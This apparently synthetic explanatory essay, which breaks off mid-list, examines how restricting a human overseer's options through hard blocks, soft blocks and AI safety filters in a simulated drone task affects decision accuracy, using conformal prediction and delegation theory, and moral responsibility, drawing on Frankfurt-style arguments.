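# Restricting the options of a human overseer: effects on safety, control and accountability

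## What it means to restrict an overseer's options

An overseer is a person who monitors an automated system and intervenes when needed. Many overseers intervene by choosing from a list of actions on a screen. Software may shorten that list, usually so that nobody can pick a dangerous action by mistake.

In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) built an experimental task in which a person oversees a simulated delivery drone that flies on its own. The person watches its camera picture and readings that include altitude, battery level, wind speed and the distance to the next obstacle. A warning sounds because the drone is heading for some trees. Ten seconds later the picture disappears and six buttons appear: fly higher, fly lower, fly left, fly right, land immediately, and land at a named location. Four are grey and cannot be clicked because a second piece of software, a simulated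 AI, has classed those actions as unsafe. The person has seven seconds to choose between the other two.

The two buttons that still work make up the overseer's option set, meaning the actions the interface lets the overseer select at a given moment. Six was already a short list, though. A pilot with a joystick could slow down, or climb and turn at once. The experimenters offered six buttons in place of full control partly so that people who had never flown a drone could do the task. A restriction is therefore always relative to some longer list, and "two out of six" is a different restriction from "two out of everything the drone can do". The clock shortens the list as well. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that an override button which works only for a split second may give a person no real power to override anything.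 (They write "oversight person" throughout, because of what "overseer" connotes in the United States.)

A hard block is a restriction the overseer cannot lift, such as a greyed-out button. A soft block is a warning or obstacle the overseer can override. For example, the "fly lower" option still works, but only after the overseer is shown the wind speed and clicks "continue anyway".

Hospitals use a similar pair of terms, loosely, for their ordering software. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, describe a soft-stop as an alert that a doctor usually need only acknowledge, and a hard-stop as one that prevents the doctor from going ahead with a dangerous order. But a doctor can get past some of their hard-stops by calling a pharmacist or a specialist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*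 uses "hard-stop" for an alert that the prescriber only has to respond to before moving on. An alert that the prescriber can dismiss with a click is a soft block, whatever the hospital calls it. A required phone call is also a soft block, though one that takes more effort to pass, unless the pharmacist can refuse. In that case it is a hard block, and the pharmacist rather than the doctor has the power to lift it.

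### From a recommendation to a single button

The mildest form, a recommendation, is barely a restriction. The software marks "fly higher" as the best action but leaves all six buttons working. The recommendation may still considerably change what the overseer does, because people tend to accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves (automation bias). The forms are ordered by what they leave the overseer able to do, not by how strongly they influence her.

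A soft block makes an action take more time or effort. In a hospital, this may mean one more click in a long day. If an overseer has only seven seconds to act, reading and dismissing a warning could use up that time, and the soft block would then work much like a hard one.

The next restriction is a hard block on some of the actions, as with the four grey buttons. The overseer still chooses, but only from the remaining actions.

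In the most restrictive case, the software offers one action, which the overseer can approve or ignore. Whether she has a real choice depends on what happens if she does nothing. Ignoring a bad suggestion can prevent a crash if a drone hovers in place until somebody answers, but it achieves nothing if the drone flies on into the trees. Sterz and colleagues call options like the latter "pseudo-options" because they only seem to let the person influence the system, as with a broken stop button. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line for no reason.

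This order differs from the best-known scale of automation, the ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them down to a few, at level 4 it suggests one, and at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the human approves. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the scale to 36 papers on data-analysis tools in which person and software share the initiative, and placed 20 of them at the level where the software offers a few options.

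The scale's phrase "narrows down to a few" does not specify whether the person can still reach the other options. A search engine that puts ten results on its first page and an interface that disables four buttons both narrow the selection, but only the searcher can still reach the rest, by going to page two. The scale also places a single suggestion that the person can ignore higher than a cut to two options, although the suggestion restricts the person less.

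*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) argues that placing human control and computer control at opposite ends of a single line makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. One counterexample is a pump that lets patients with severe pain release a painkiller by squeezing a trigger. The pump will not respond again for six to ten minutes, and it caps the total dose over one to four hours. Patients cannot lift either limit, but Shneiderman still counts the design as one of high human control because they decide when to take the drug and, within the limits, how much. The number of blocked actions is therefore a poor measure of lost control, and it matters more whether the person had any good use for those actions.

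### Who sets the restriction, and whether it shows

Some blocks rely only on a fixed rule. Shneiderman mentions the reverse thrust on jet engines, which a pilot can engage only once a strain gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground, and the self-cleaning oven, whose door stays locked above 600°F. Engineers can write such a rule down, test it, and print it in the manual before anybody uses the machine. The rule should go wrong only if its sensor fails or in a situation the engineers did not foresee.

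The drone's grey buttons, by contrast, come from a separate safety filter that classifies the six actions afresh in each situation, so no manual can list in advance what it will block. To judge how far to rely on the filter, an overseer would need to know how often it is wrong and in what conditions, which is a lot to consider in seven seconds.

The overseen system may also draw up the list of options itself. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, describes a remote overseer responsible for a fleet of driverless vehicles who doesn't watch any of them continuously. When a vehicle in a critical situation requests help, the overseer receives its location, the reason for the request and some possible courses of action, perhaps as "structured, pre-selected options". If the vehicle's own software selects these options, the fault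 that caused the trouble can also make the list unreliable. A car whose sensors miss a flooded stretch of road may drive towards the water and also include that road among the routes it offers. A separate filter that reads the same sensors has the same weakness, so the filter should use separate data as well as a separate program.

Restrictions also differ in whether the overseer can see them. A greyed-out button stays on the screen, while other designs remove the option without trace. In *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records*, Lewkowicz, Wohlbrandt and Boettinger (2020) found three studies of hospitals that had removed the option to order a certain test from the ordering system or from the doctor's list. The standard classification of clinical decision support tools had no category for this, so they added one called "restriction of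 choice".

A doctor who has ordered a test for years will notice if it is missing from the options, but a new doctor may not realise that anything is missing. If a drone's "fly higher" button is greyed out, the overseer learns that the action exists and that the software has ruled it out. If she thinks the software is wrong, she can say so, though the reply may come too late to prevent a crash. If the button never appears, she has much less reason to suspect an error. Hiding an option therefore deprives her of knowledge as well as power. It also limits what an investigator can fairly ask afterwards, because asking why she did not object makes sense only if she could see something to object to.

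### Two reasons for having an overseer

Organisations have a person oversee an automated system for two main reasons. One is to prevent harm, because the person may notice a problem the system missed and act on it. The other is to keep someone accountable, so that after an accident a person can explain the decision and deserves the blame if it was a bad one.

Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main objective of oversight and accountability as one of several others. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, oversight should likewise prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list correcting errors and providing accountability as separate roles that a person can fill in an automated process. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) observes that people often invoke the human in the loop as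 a safeguard for both safety and accountability, as if one arrangement would necessarily provide both.

A restriction serves the first purpose by disabling buttons that would do damage if the overseer pressed them by mistake. Watching a drone that nearly always flies well is dull, and an overseer whose mind has wandered may press the wrong button when the alarm sounds.

The second purpose requires the overseer to be morally responsible for the outcome, not just named as the person on duty. On the usual philosophical account, which Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) adopt in *Don't blame me*, a person is morally responsible for a crash only if her conduct contributed to it and she understood the situation well enough. Removing buttons removes things she might have done differently, so the result depends less on her decision. In the extreme case, the filter wrongly leaves only one button, and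 the drone crashes whether she clicks it or not. Faas and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a restriction can make oversight safer while undermining the responsibility the person was there to take. Her employer can still blame her, and they add that she may end up as a scapegoat. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* contains the same warning, because these arrangements often fail in ways the human cannot control.

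Sterz and colleagues see, at first sight, no inherent conflict between reducing risk and keeping people responsible. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has intentions that fit the role, so her power to avert a crash is also part of what makes her answerable for one. That seems right about the overseer, but the people who install a filter want fewer crashes and may not mind where the improvement comes from. A good filter can take over work that the overseer used to do, which makes the drone safer but reduces her part in its safety, so reducing risk does not always help keep people responsible.

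They do not always differ. If all four grey buttons would have led to a crash, and the overseer could have worked that out herself, she has lost no option she would have wanted to use.

### Accuracy, influence, feeling and blame

A restriction can score well on one measure and badly on another, so researchers need more than one. Four quantities matter, and writers on oversight do not always distinguish them.

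**Accuracy** is the share of cases in which the chosen action turns out to be right. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas and colleagues counted a decision as accurate if the drone did not crash, and a missed deadline as a failure. Accuracy in this sense measures the overseer and the filter together, so it can be high even if the overseer contributes nothing.

**Actual influence** is how much the person's own decisions shape what happens. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, separate it from role responsibility, which is just the set of duties that somebody has given the person. They also put a number on it, for the case of a person who works with an alarm. Call the person's choice X and the alarm's output Y. Their measure is

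H(X|Y) / H(X)

where H(X) is the entropy of the person's choices, that is, how uncertain one is about them beforehand, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows what the alarm indicated. If the alarm fully determines what the person does, the ratio is 0. If the person's choices are independent of the alarm, it is 1. The measure is an average over many decisions, so it cannot apportion responsibility for one particular crash. Nor does it reward good judgment: someone who ignored the alarm and tossed a coin would score 1.

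**Felt control and felt responsibility** are how much control and responsibility the overseer reports having. Douer and Meyer treat this as a separate quantity because people may misjudge their own contribution. The questionnaire in *Don't blame me* has one item on being in control of the crash, others on having caused it or been able to prevent it, and another on being responsible for it. These are different feelings, so a participant could reasonably agree with one item and reject another.

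**Assigned blame** is how far other people, such as observers, employers or courts, hold the overseer responsible. Researchers cannot measure it from the overseer's answers. The drone questionnaire includes a question about blame, but it measures how much participants blamed themselves.

The same accident can be assessed in four ways, with quite different results. Suppose a drone is over a busy road and the filter has disabled five of the overseer's six buttons, leaving only "land immediately". She clicks it and the drone comes down on a car. The decision was inaccurate. Her influence was close to nil if the drone would have come down there anyway. She may feel that she caused the accident, because she pressed the button and watched the result. The operator's log has her name and the time of the click, but possibly no record that the other buttons were disabled.

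## Theory of when a shorter list of options improves decisions

Removing options from a list helps an overseer who would have wrongly picked one of them, but it prevents a correct decision when the right option is among those removed. Whether accuracy rises overall depends on how often each happens.

Suppose that exactly one option is correct in each case. Under a hard block, the overseer can be right only if the filter has left that option on the list. Let c be the filter's coverage, the share of cases in which the shortened list still contains the correct option. Let s be the share of those cases in which she then picks it. In all other cases she is wrong whatever she does, so

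accuracy = c × s + (1 − c) × 0 = c × s

The table below gives invented numbers for one overseer who is shown three lists of different lengths. When a list has only one option, she always accepts it.

| List | Coverage | Success when the correct option is on the list | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six options | 100% | 55% | 55% |
| Two options | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| One option | 70% | 100% | 70% |

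The two-option list beats the full one as long as its coverage is above 0.55/0.80, or about 69%. The filter could remove the correct option in almost a third of cases and the overseer would still do no worse than with all six options. The software choosing alone is right 70% of the time, so asking a person to choose from the two-option list is only worthwhile if its coverage is at least 0.70/0.80, or 87.5%. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and a machine together do better than either would alone, as they do here at 76%.

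The 80% is easy to estimate wrongly because it applies only to cases in which the filter kept the correct option. Those cases may be easier than average, since fog that causes errors in the filter probably causes errors by the overseer too. An engineer should therefore measure the figure with the real filter running. Faas and colleagues gave their drone overseers a filter that was always correct, so their experiment shows the benefit of a shorter list but not the harm from a filter that sometimes removes the correct option.

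### When a soft block does better

A soft block gives the overseer a way out when the filter is wrong, but she may also use it when the filter is right. Call her success on the covered cases s′ and the share of the filter's mistakes that she puts right r. Then

accuracy = c × s′ + (1 − c) × r

Suppose that the chance to override lowers her success within the list from 80% to 76%, because she sometimes leaves a list that held the right answer. Suppose also that she rescues 40% of the cases in which the filter removed the correct option. The results at two levels of coverage are:

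- At 95% coverage, the hard block gives 0.95 × 0.80 = 76.0%, and the soft block gives 0.95 × 0.76 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 74.2%.
- At 85% coverage, the hard block gives 0.85 × 0.80 = 68.0%, and the soft block gives 0.85 × 0.76 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 70.6%.

The two designs perform equally well at a coverage of 0.40/0.44, or about 91%. A hard block therefore needs a filter with high coverage, and how high depends on how well the overseer can recognise the filter's mistakes.

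Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compare the same two designs, which they call "strict" and "lenient", for people who label pictures. They favour the strict design partly because it requires less of the person. Under the lenient design, accuracy depends on the person's sense of when to distrust the list, which a designer can't set in advance. The strict design also did better in their experiment.

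De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, explain that result with a count. With the lenient version, people rescued fewer cases by choosing a label outside the list than they got wrong when the true label was on it. But this count can't explain the result by itself, because people also choose wrongly from the list under a hard block. The rescues should be compared only with the extra failures that the override causes. In the example at 85% coverage, the overseer rescues 6% of all cases and fails in 20.4% with the correct option on the list. The override causes only 3.4 percentage points of those failures, so the soft block still leads to more correct decisions.

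### Building a list with a chosen coverage

This section has so far taken coverage as given, but a statistical method called conformal prediction lets a designer choose it. The method needs software that scores every option, and a set of past cases that have known answers and were not used to train the software. To get 95% coverage from 99 such cases, the designer proceeds as follows.

1. For each past case, take the score that the software gave to the correct option, say 0.70 out of 1, and subtract it from 1. The result, 0.30, is the calibration score. A high one means that the software thought the correct answer unlikely.
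2. Sort the 99 calibration scores from low to high and take the 95th. The general rule is to multiply the number of cases plus one by the desired coverage and round up, and 100 × 0.95 is 95. Suppose the 95th score is 0.88.
3. In a new case, subtract each option's score from 1 in the same way, and keep every option for which the result is 0.88 or less. In other words, keep every option that the software scores at 0.12 or more.

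If the software gives "fly higher" a score of 0.62, "fly left" 0.25 and each of the other four buttons 0.07 or less, two buttons stay. If it spreads its scores more evenly, three or four may stay. The length of the list therefore varies with the software's uncertainty, and the example simplifies this by fixing the list at two options.

The method depends on an assumption called exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains in terms of ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its calibration score is equally likely to have any rank among all 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, and whenever it is, the correct option is on the list. This coverage holds even if the software's scores aren't true probabilities, though poor scores make the lists longer. According to De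 Toni and colleagues, coverage with m past cases lies between the chosen level and that level plus 1/(m + 1), which here means between 95% and 96%.

This guarantee holds only on average, over possible sets of past cases as well as new ones, so a particular filter calibrated on just 99 past cases could easily have a true coverage of 92%. It also fails if conditions change, for example if the designer calibrated the filter in summer and the drones fly in winter.

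The 95% is also an average across cases and does not apply to each individual case, though Hullman and colleagues note that writers sometimes read it as if it did. For example, a filter could cover 99% of cases in clear weather and 75% in fog, which averages 95% if one flight in six meets fog. With the overseer's other numbers unchanged, the hard block then gives 79% in clear weather against 76% for the soft block, but 60% against 67% in fog. The better design would be hard in clear weather and soft in fog, but an operator who knows only the average coverage cannot tell this.

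Conformal prediction also leaves open which coverage to choose. Higher coverage means longer lists, which are harder to choose from, so s falls as c rises. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez look for the best balance by trial. With 99 past cases there are only 99 different thresholds, but testing each on many people would be slow, so they speed up the search with an assumption they call **counterfactual monotonicity**. Under this assumption, a person who picks correctly from a list would also have picked correctly from any shortened version that still contains the correct option.

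The designer can then learn about many thresholds from one observed choice. An overseer who picks correctly from four options would also have picked correctly from any shorter list that kept the correct option, and would have failed with any list that dropped it. The designer can start with the middle threshold, halve the remaining candidates after each choice, and learn something about all 99 thresholds from about seven choices.

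Nobody can test the assumption directly, because the same person can't face the same case for the first time with both lists. A weaker version, **interventional monotonicity**, requires only that people do at least as well on average with the shorter list, and researchers can test that by giving different people different lists. Both versions are plausible if shortening the list only removes distractions. But an overseer who sees "fly higher" greyed out may conclude that something is above the drone and land in a hurry, even though "fly left" is correct, still available, and what she might have chosen with all six buttons working.

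### Cases the overseer would have got right alone

In the worked example, the shorter list raises accuracy by 21 percentage points, but it also leads the person to some wrong decisions where she would have decided correctly on her own. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. Under counterfactual monotonicity, it happens only when the filter removes the correct option she would have chosen.

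If the filter's errors and the overseer's are independent, the harm in the example is 0.05 × 0.55 = 2.75% of cases. Out of 400 cases, the filter removes the correct option in 20, and she would have got 11 of those right without the filter. It also lets her get 95 cases right that she would have got wrong, so the net gain is 84.

Assuming that the filter's errors are independent of the overseer's is convenient, but probably wrong. If the same conditions cause both to fail, the harm may be close to zero. If she is good at exactly the cases the filter gets wrong, she could have got all 20 right without it, so the harm is at most 5%. The harm is therefore largest when the overseer's knowledge makes up for the software's gaps, which is also when she is most valuable.

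Without counterfactual monotonicity, the 5% ceiling no longer holds, since a shorter list might also confuse her when it includes the correct option. Straitouri and colleagues derive an upper bound from the weaker assumption by adding every covered case that people get wrong when they decide alone. In the example, this gives 2.75% + 0.95 × 45% = 45.5%, which is too loose to be of much use, and they acknowledge that the gap is often large. But their bound uses only unaided decisions. If the designer also knows that she succeeds in 80% of covered cases with the short list, the list can harm her in at most the other 20%, which lowers the ceiling to 21.75%.

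A designer who accepts the stronger assumption can limit harm in advance, without first letting the filter loose on anyone. The method is **conformal risk control**, which works like conformal prediction but counts harmful cases where conformal prediction counts missing answers. The designer needs past cases for which three things are known: the software's scores, the correct option and the option that a person chose with the full list. For each possible threshold, the designer counts the cases in which the person was right and the filter would have removed her choice. The designer then picks the strictest threshold for which

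(number of harmful cases + 1) / (number of past cases + 1)

is no higher than the chosen limit. With 199 past cases and a limit of 2%, the filter may harm at most 3 of them, because 4/200 is 2%. The extra 1 in each place allows for the new case, which might turn out to be harmful as well. As with coverage, the guarantee is an average and fails if conditions change.

Limiting harm can reduce accuracy. In the example, bringing harm down from 2.75% to 2% requires raising coverage to about 96.4%, which means longer lists. If the longer lists reduce success within the list from 80% to 78%, accuracy drops from 76% to about 75%. Straitouri and colleagues also found such a trade-off in data from human subjects. Their measure treats all mistakes as equally bad, though a drone coming down in a hedge is much less serious than one coming down on a motorway.

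The list that maximizes a person's accuracy can leave out the option most likely to be correct. De Toni and colleagues construct a case with three options, where A is correct with probability 40%, B with 35% and C with 25%. When A is correct, the person guesses evenly among all three. When B or C is correct, she picks it 60% of the time and otherwise picks A. With the full list she is right in 49% of cases. The best list for her contains only B and C, which she never confuses with each other, so she is right whenever either is correct, or 60% of the time. Conformal prediction can't produce that list because it keeps the options with the highest scores, and A has the highest score.

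By the accuracy identity, this list has a coverage of 60% and a success rate of 100%. It does counterfactual harm in the 13% of cases where A was correct and she would have guessed it. An operator would struggle to explain to an investigator why the software had, by design, hidden the most likely answer. De Toni and colleagues also prove that finding the best list is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of options grows. With six buttons, though, there are only 63 possible lists, so a computer could check them all, and the harder task is to learn how a particular overseer confuses the options.

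### Keeping every action that scores close to the best

Overseeing a drone may take a series of decisions, each of which changes the next situation. There may then be no single correct action, only actions that lead to better or worse results later. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) propose a simple rule for such tasks. The software scores every action by its predicted later results and rescales the scores to between 0 and 1. The interface then offers the best action and every other action that scores within ε of it. At ε = 0 the person gets one action, and at ε = 1 she gets all of them. In between, the list is short when one action scores well above the rest and longer when several score close to the best.

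The designer tunes ε by letting people work with different values and comparing their total results. To make this easier, the rule adds a small random amount to the score of every action except the best. Whether an action near the cut-off stays is then partly random, so average results change gradually with ε, and testing one value also gives information about nearby values. Unlike conformal prediction, the rule does not guarantee any particular coverage. It always keeps the top-scored action, even if all the actions are bad.

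A person choosing from the software's list can do better than the software because she may have information it lacks. Straitouri and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has talked to the patient. The software can only find the action that is best on average across all the situations that look the same in its data. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "fly higher" is right in 52% of such situations and "fly left" in the other 48%. The software always picks "fly higher", but the two options are close enough that both stay on the list at ε = 0.1. An overseer who has heard on the radio about a helicopter overhead knows to go left. If she reads such situations correctly 75% of the time, she is right more often than the software, which is right 52% of the time.

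She can use her information when the software is undecided, but not when it scores "fly left" so low that the rule removes that option. With a split of 85% to 15%, the rule would remove it, and she would be wrong in the 15% of cases in which left was the only way out.

A person choosing from a shorter list can improve on the software's decisions even when the software has all the data. In the firefighting game that Straitouri and colleagues used to test the rule, the software worked from the full state of the game, yet people using its lists did slightly better than the software alone. Its scores were only estimates, and people could improve on some of them. If the person has no extra information and the scores are as good as the data allow, her choice adds nothing. Hullman and colleagues expect automation to give the best decisions in that situation, but note that an organisation may still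 keep a human for liability reasons.

### Overseers who want something else

An overseer may also choose badly on purpose. If her employer blames her for every crash but never for a late parcel, she has good reason to land the drone at each alarm. Economists have studied this problem, called **optimal delegation**, since Bengt Holmström's work in the 1970s. A principal, such as the employer, lets a better-informed agent with somewhat different interests decide. The principal can't pay the agent to behave differently and can only decide which choices to allow.

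Anesi and Seidmann (2009) set out the standard case in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*. Suppose the choice is the drone's speed, from 0 to 1. The employer's best speed, t, depends on wind and visibility. The overseer knows t, while the employer knows only that it is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The overseer is paid per delivery and so prefers a faster speed, t + b. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual speed and its preferred speed.

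With full discretion the overseer always flies b too fast, which costs the employer b². If the employer fixes the speed, the best choice is 1/2, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. A cap on speed does better than either when b is below 1/2. To find the best cap k, note that it stops the overseer only when t + b is above k, so when t lies between k − b and 1. In those cases she flies at exactly k. The employer would like that speed to match the average t of those cases, which is (k − b + 1)/2. Setting k equal to this average gives

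k = 1 − b

When t is below 1 − 2b, the overseer flies at her preferred speed and the employer loses b². In the remaining cases the speed is 1 − b, and the error ranges evenly from b too fast to b too slow. The employer's average loss is therefore

(1 − 2b) × b² + (2/3) × b³ = b² − (4/3) × b³

For b = 0.2, the cap is 0.8 and the loss is 0.029, compared with 0.040 under full discretion. For b = 0.4, the cap falls to 0.6. The loss under full discretion is then 0.160, almost twice the loss from a fixed speed, but the loss under the cap is 0.075, which is lower than both. When b is above 1/2, the employer should fix the speed without consulting anyone.

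The more the overseer's interests diverge from the employer's, the tighter the cap should be. Leaving her some choice is useful because she knows things the employer doesn't, and it becomes more useful as that private information grows. If the best speed varied over a range twice as wide, the loss from a fixed speed would be 0.333, four times as much as before, while the loss under a cap for b = 0.2 would rise only to 0.035.

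Unlike in the accuracy identity, the overseer here makes no mistakes, but the employer restricts her anyway. The remedy also differs, because a speed cap is a fixed rule and needs no filter.

A simple cap is not always best. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) characterise the best set of permitted choices more generally and show that it is a single unbroken range when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently close. In other cases, the principal may do better by banning an option in the middle. Anesi and Seidmann give the example of a jury that is too keen to reach a verdict and might settle on manslaughter when it can't agree on murder. A judge removes this compromise by telling the jury not to convict of a lesser offence that clearly did not happen.

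An employer who doesn't know how biased each overseer is could let overseers choose between different sets of limits and learn from their choices, or could give them all the same limits. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that a single cap for everybody is best if the employer's utility is sufficiently concave, which roughly means that large errors do disproportionate harm to the employer. This condition fits safety work, where the worst outcomes matter most, so the result gives some support for setting the same limits for all overseers.

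The standard model also assumes that the overseer already knows t. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) studies an agent who has to make an effort to learn t, and who makes less effort if there is little left to decide. The best set of choices then often excludes the option she would pick without learning t, along with those close to it, to give her a reason to learn it. This seems dangerous for the drone's overseer in an emergency, because if she still doesn't know what is going on, she can't choose the option that is safest without that knowledge.

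The effect on effort also matters for ordinary filters. An overseer who expects the software to leave her two buttons has less reason to watch the camera before the alarm, so the 80% success rate in the worked example may not last. At 95% coverage, that rate would have to fall below about 58%, little better than choosing between the two at random, before she did worse than she used to with all six buttons.

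## Theory of how fewer options change responsibility

Some crashes will still happen even when a filter raises accuracy, and after each one people will ask whether the overseer deserves the blame. In the account that Faas and colleagues adopt, this depends on her contribution to the crash (the **causal condition**) and her understanding of the situation (the **epistemic condition**). *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a control condition instead of the causal one. The control condition is stricter, because someone who is shoved through a shop window by a stranger contributes to the damage but has no control over it.

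Giving a drone's overseer fewer options can take away her control over what the drone does, but she still contributes to the outcome because she clicks a button and the drone responds to the command. Whether she is to blame therefore depends on how much control a person needs to be responsible.

### Six options, two options and one

Suppose all six buttons work and the air on the left is clear, but the overseer clicks "fly higher" and the drone hits a branch. She meets the causal condition, since a different button would have saved the drone. Whether she meets the epistemic condition is less certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses four things a person may need to be aware of before she deserves blame: what she is doing, what makes it wrong, what could follow from it, and what else she could do. This overseer knows which button she is clicking and that crashes are bad. She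 may not know about the branch or the clear air, because the camera picture disappears before she has to choose.

*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study which found that people in automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they can take over. The drone's overseer gets ten seconds to look and seven to choose. Even with all six buttons, she may lack the understanding that would make her responsible.

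Some philosophers think that an overseer is responsible only if she has the relevant facts consciously in mind when she acts. On that view an overseer in a hurry nearly always has an excuse, because nobody can think through the wind, the battery and six possible actions in seven seconds. Others also count what she knows without thinking about it at the time, such as what she learned in training about gusts near trees. This view seems to fit skilled work better, because people do most of it without consciously going through their reasons.

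An overseer's ignorance is a poor excuse if it is her own fault. In the encyclopedia's example, a man working at a gym presses what he thinks is a light switch and starts a treadmill while someone is standing on it. He may still be to blame if he had thrown away the operating booklet without reading it. An overseer who skipped the training on the filter is in much the same position.

Now suppose the filter leaves two buttons. If one would save the drone and the other would crash it, her click decides the outcome. If both would crash it, she chooses only how it crashes. The greyed-out buttons also affect what she understands. When the filter is right, she has four fewer actions to consider. But when it has wrongly greyed out "fly left", she has reason to believe that flying left is dangerous. If the filter has been right in 95% of past cases, she can hardly be at fault for believing it.

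Faas and colleagues claim that if an AI left the overseer one suitable and one unsuitable action, oversight would become ineffective and it would be unreasonable to hold her responsible. This doesn't seem to follow if she can tell the two apart, because she still has a real decision to make. For example, an overseer who sees trees and flies into them anyway could have prevented the crash. The claim is more plausible if the unsuitable action is so obviously bad that nobody would pick it, since the AI has then practically made the decision for her.

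A drone overseer who has only one button can still choose to ignore it. If the drone will fly into the trees unless she presses the button, she has full power over whether it crashes, and she is responsible if she ignores the button for no good reason. She has no influence over the crash only if the drone will crash whether or not she presses the button.

An overseer's responsibility for a harm depends less on how many buttons she has than on whether any response open to her, including doing nothing, would have prevented it. But even if her drone would have crashed whatever she did, she still clicked, and it may matter to her responsibility whether she did so gladly.

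### When she could not have done otherwise

The common excuse "I had no choice" rests on the **principle of alternative possibilities**, which holds that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently. Philosophers on both sides of the free-will debate took this for granted until Frankfurt argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) that it is false.

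Frankfurt first considers a man, Jones, who decides for his own reasons to do something and is then threatened with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts purely out of fear, he is not responsible. If he would have given in to the threat but actually acts because of his earlier decision, Frankfurt thinks the threat does not reduce his responsibility, since it had no influence on what he did. One can object that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have defied the threat and suffered the penalty.

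To get round this, Frankfurt replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps from a twitch in Jones's face. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will make him decide for it, by hypnosis or by interfering with his brain. Jones decides for the action by himself, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he would have done the same thing for the same reasons without Black, so Frankfurt sees no ground for excusing him. He proposes instead that people are excused only if they acted as they did solely because they could not have done otherwise.

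Frankfurt adds in a footnote that a programmed machine could take Black's place, and it is easy to build one into the drone. All six buttons look normal, but the software will land the drone whichever one the overseer clicks. She can see a busy road below, but she wants to finish her shift, so she clicks "land immediately". On Frankfurt's view, she is as much to blame as if all the buttons had worked.

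A colleague in the same situation wants to fly left, finds that button grey and clicks "land immediately" because nothing else works. Frankfurt's principle excuses her. The operator's log would be the same for both women, so a test that depends on their reasons is difficult to apply in practice. Frankfurt concedes that it can be very hard to know which motive led a person to act. An operator could get some evidence by asking overseers what they intend to do before the list appears. Sterz and colleagues mention a similar arrangement, in which people decide for themselves before seeing the software's output, to stop it from swaying their judgment.

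The philosopher David Widerker puts a question to anyone who blames a person without alternatives: what should she have done instead? *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out a related argument in two steps. If a person is to blame for doing something, she ought not to have done it, and if she ought not to have done it, she could have avoided it. A person without alternatives could not have avoided it, so she is not to blame. The argument does not apply to praise, because someone who deserves praise did what she ought to have done. One could therefore credit an overseer for willingly clicking the only button when it was the right one, without blaming her for willingly clicking it when it was wrong.

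Critics have also attacked the story about Black. If the twitch makes it certain what Jones will decide, something had already settled his decision, and it is no longer obvious that he is responsible for it. If the twitch leaves the matter open, he could have decided otherwise. Frankfurt's defenders have replied with cases in which Black needs no such sign, and the encyclopedia finds little consensus so far. People's wider views on free will do not settle which side they take. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* accepts, as Frankfurt's allies do, that people can be responsible even if prior causes fix everything they do, but still argues that Frankfurt's stories give no good reason to drop the principle.

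In Frankfurt's story, Black controls what Jones decides, whereas the drone's software controls only what happens after the overseer has decided. She is more like the man in John Locke's example. Someone carries him, asleep, into a room and locks the door. He wakes to find a person he has longed to meet, and he stays gladly. He can't leave, but he could have decided to try the door. The encyclopedia suggests that if he deserves blame for anything, it is for deciding to stay.

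The overseer who wanted to go home could likewise have clicked "fly left". The landing would still have happened, but she would have made a different decision. She is responsible for deciding to land on a road full of cars, and her employer has good reason to take her off the job. This answer accepts Frankfurt's point about the decision without blaming her for a result she could not have prevented, though his supporters may well want to hold her responsible for the result too.

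The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control. In their example, a learner steers a car to the right while an instructor with a second set of controls is ready to turn it right if she doesn't. The learner has **guidance control**, because the car turns in response to her own reasons, but she lacks **regulative control**, the power to make it go anywhere else. Guidance control may be enough for moral responsibility, but it isn't enough to prevent accidents, because an overseer who can only steer where the software was going anyway can't correct its mistakes.

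### What effective oversight requires

Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to serve it. They arrive at four conditions:

- **Causal power** is the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world, here the drone or the harm it may do.
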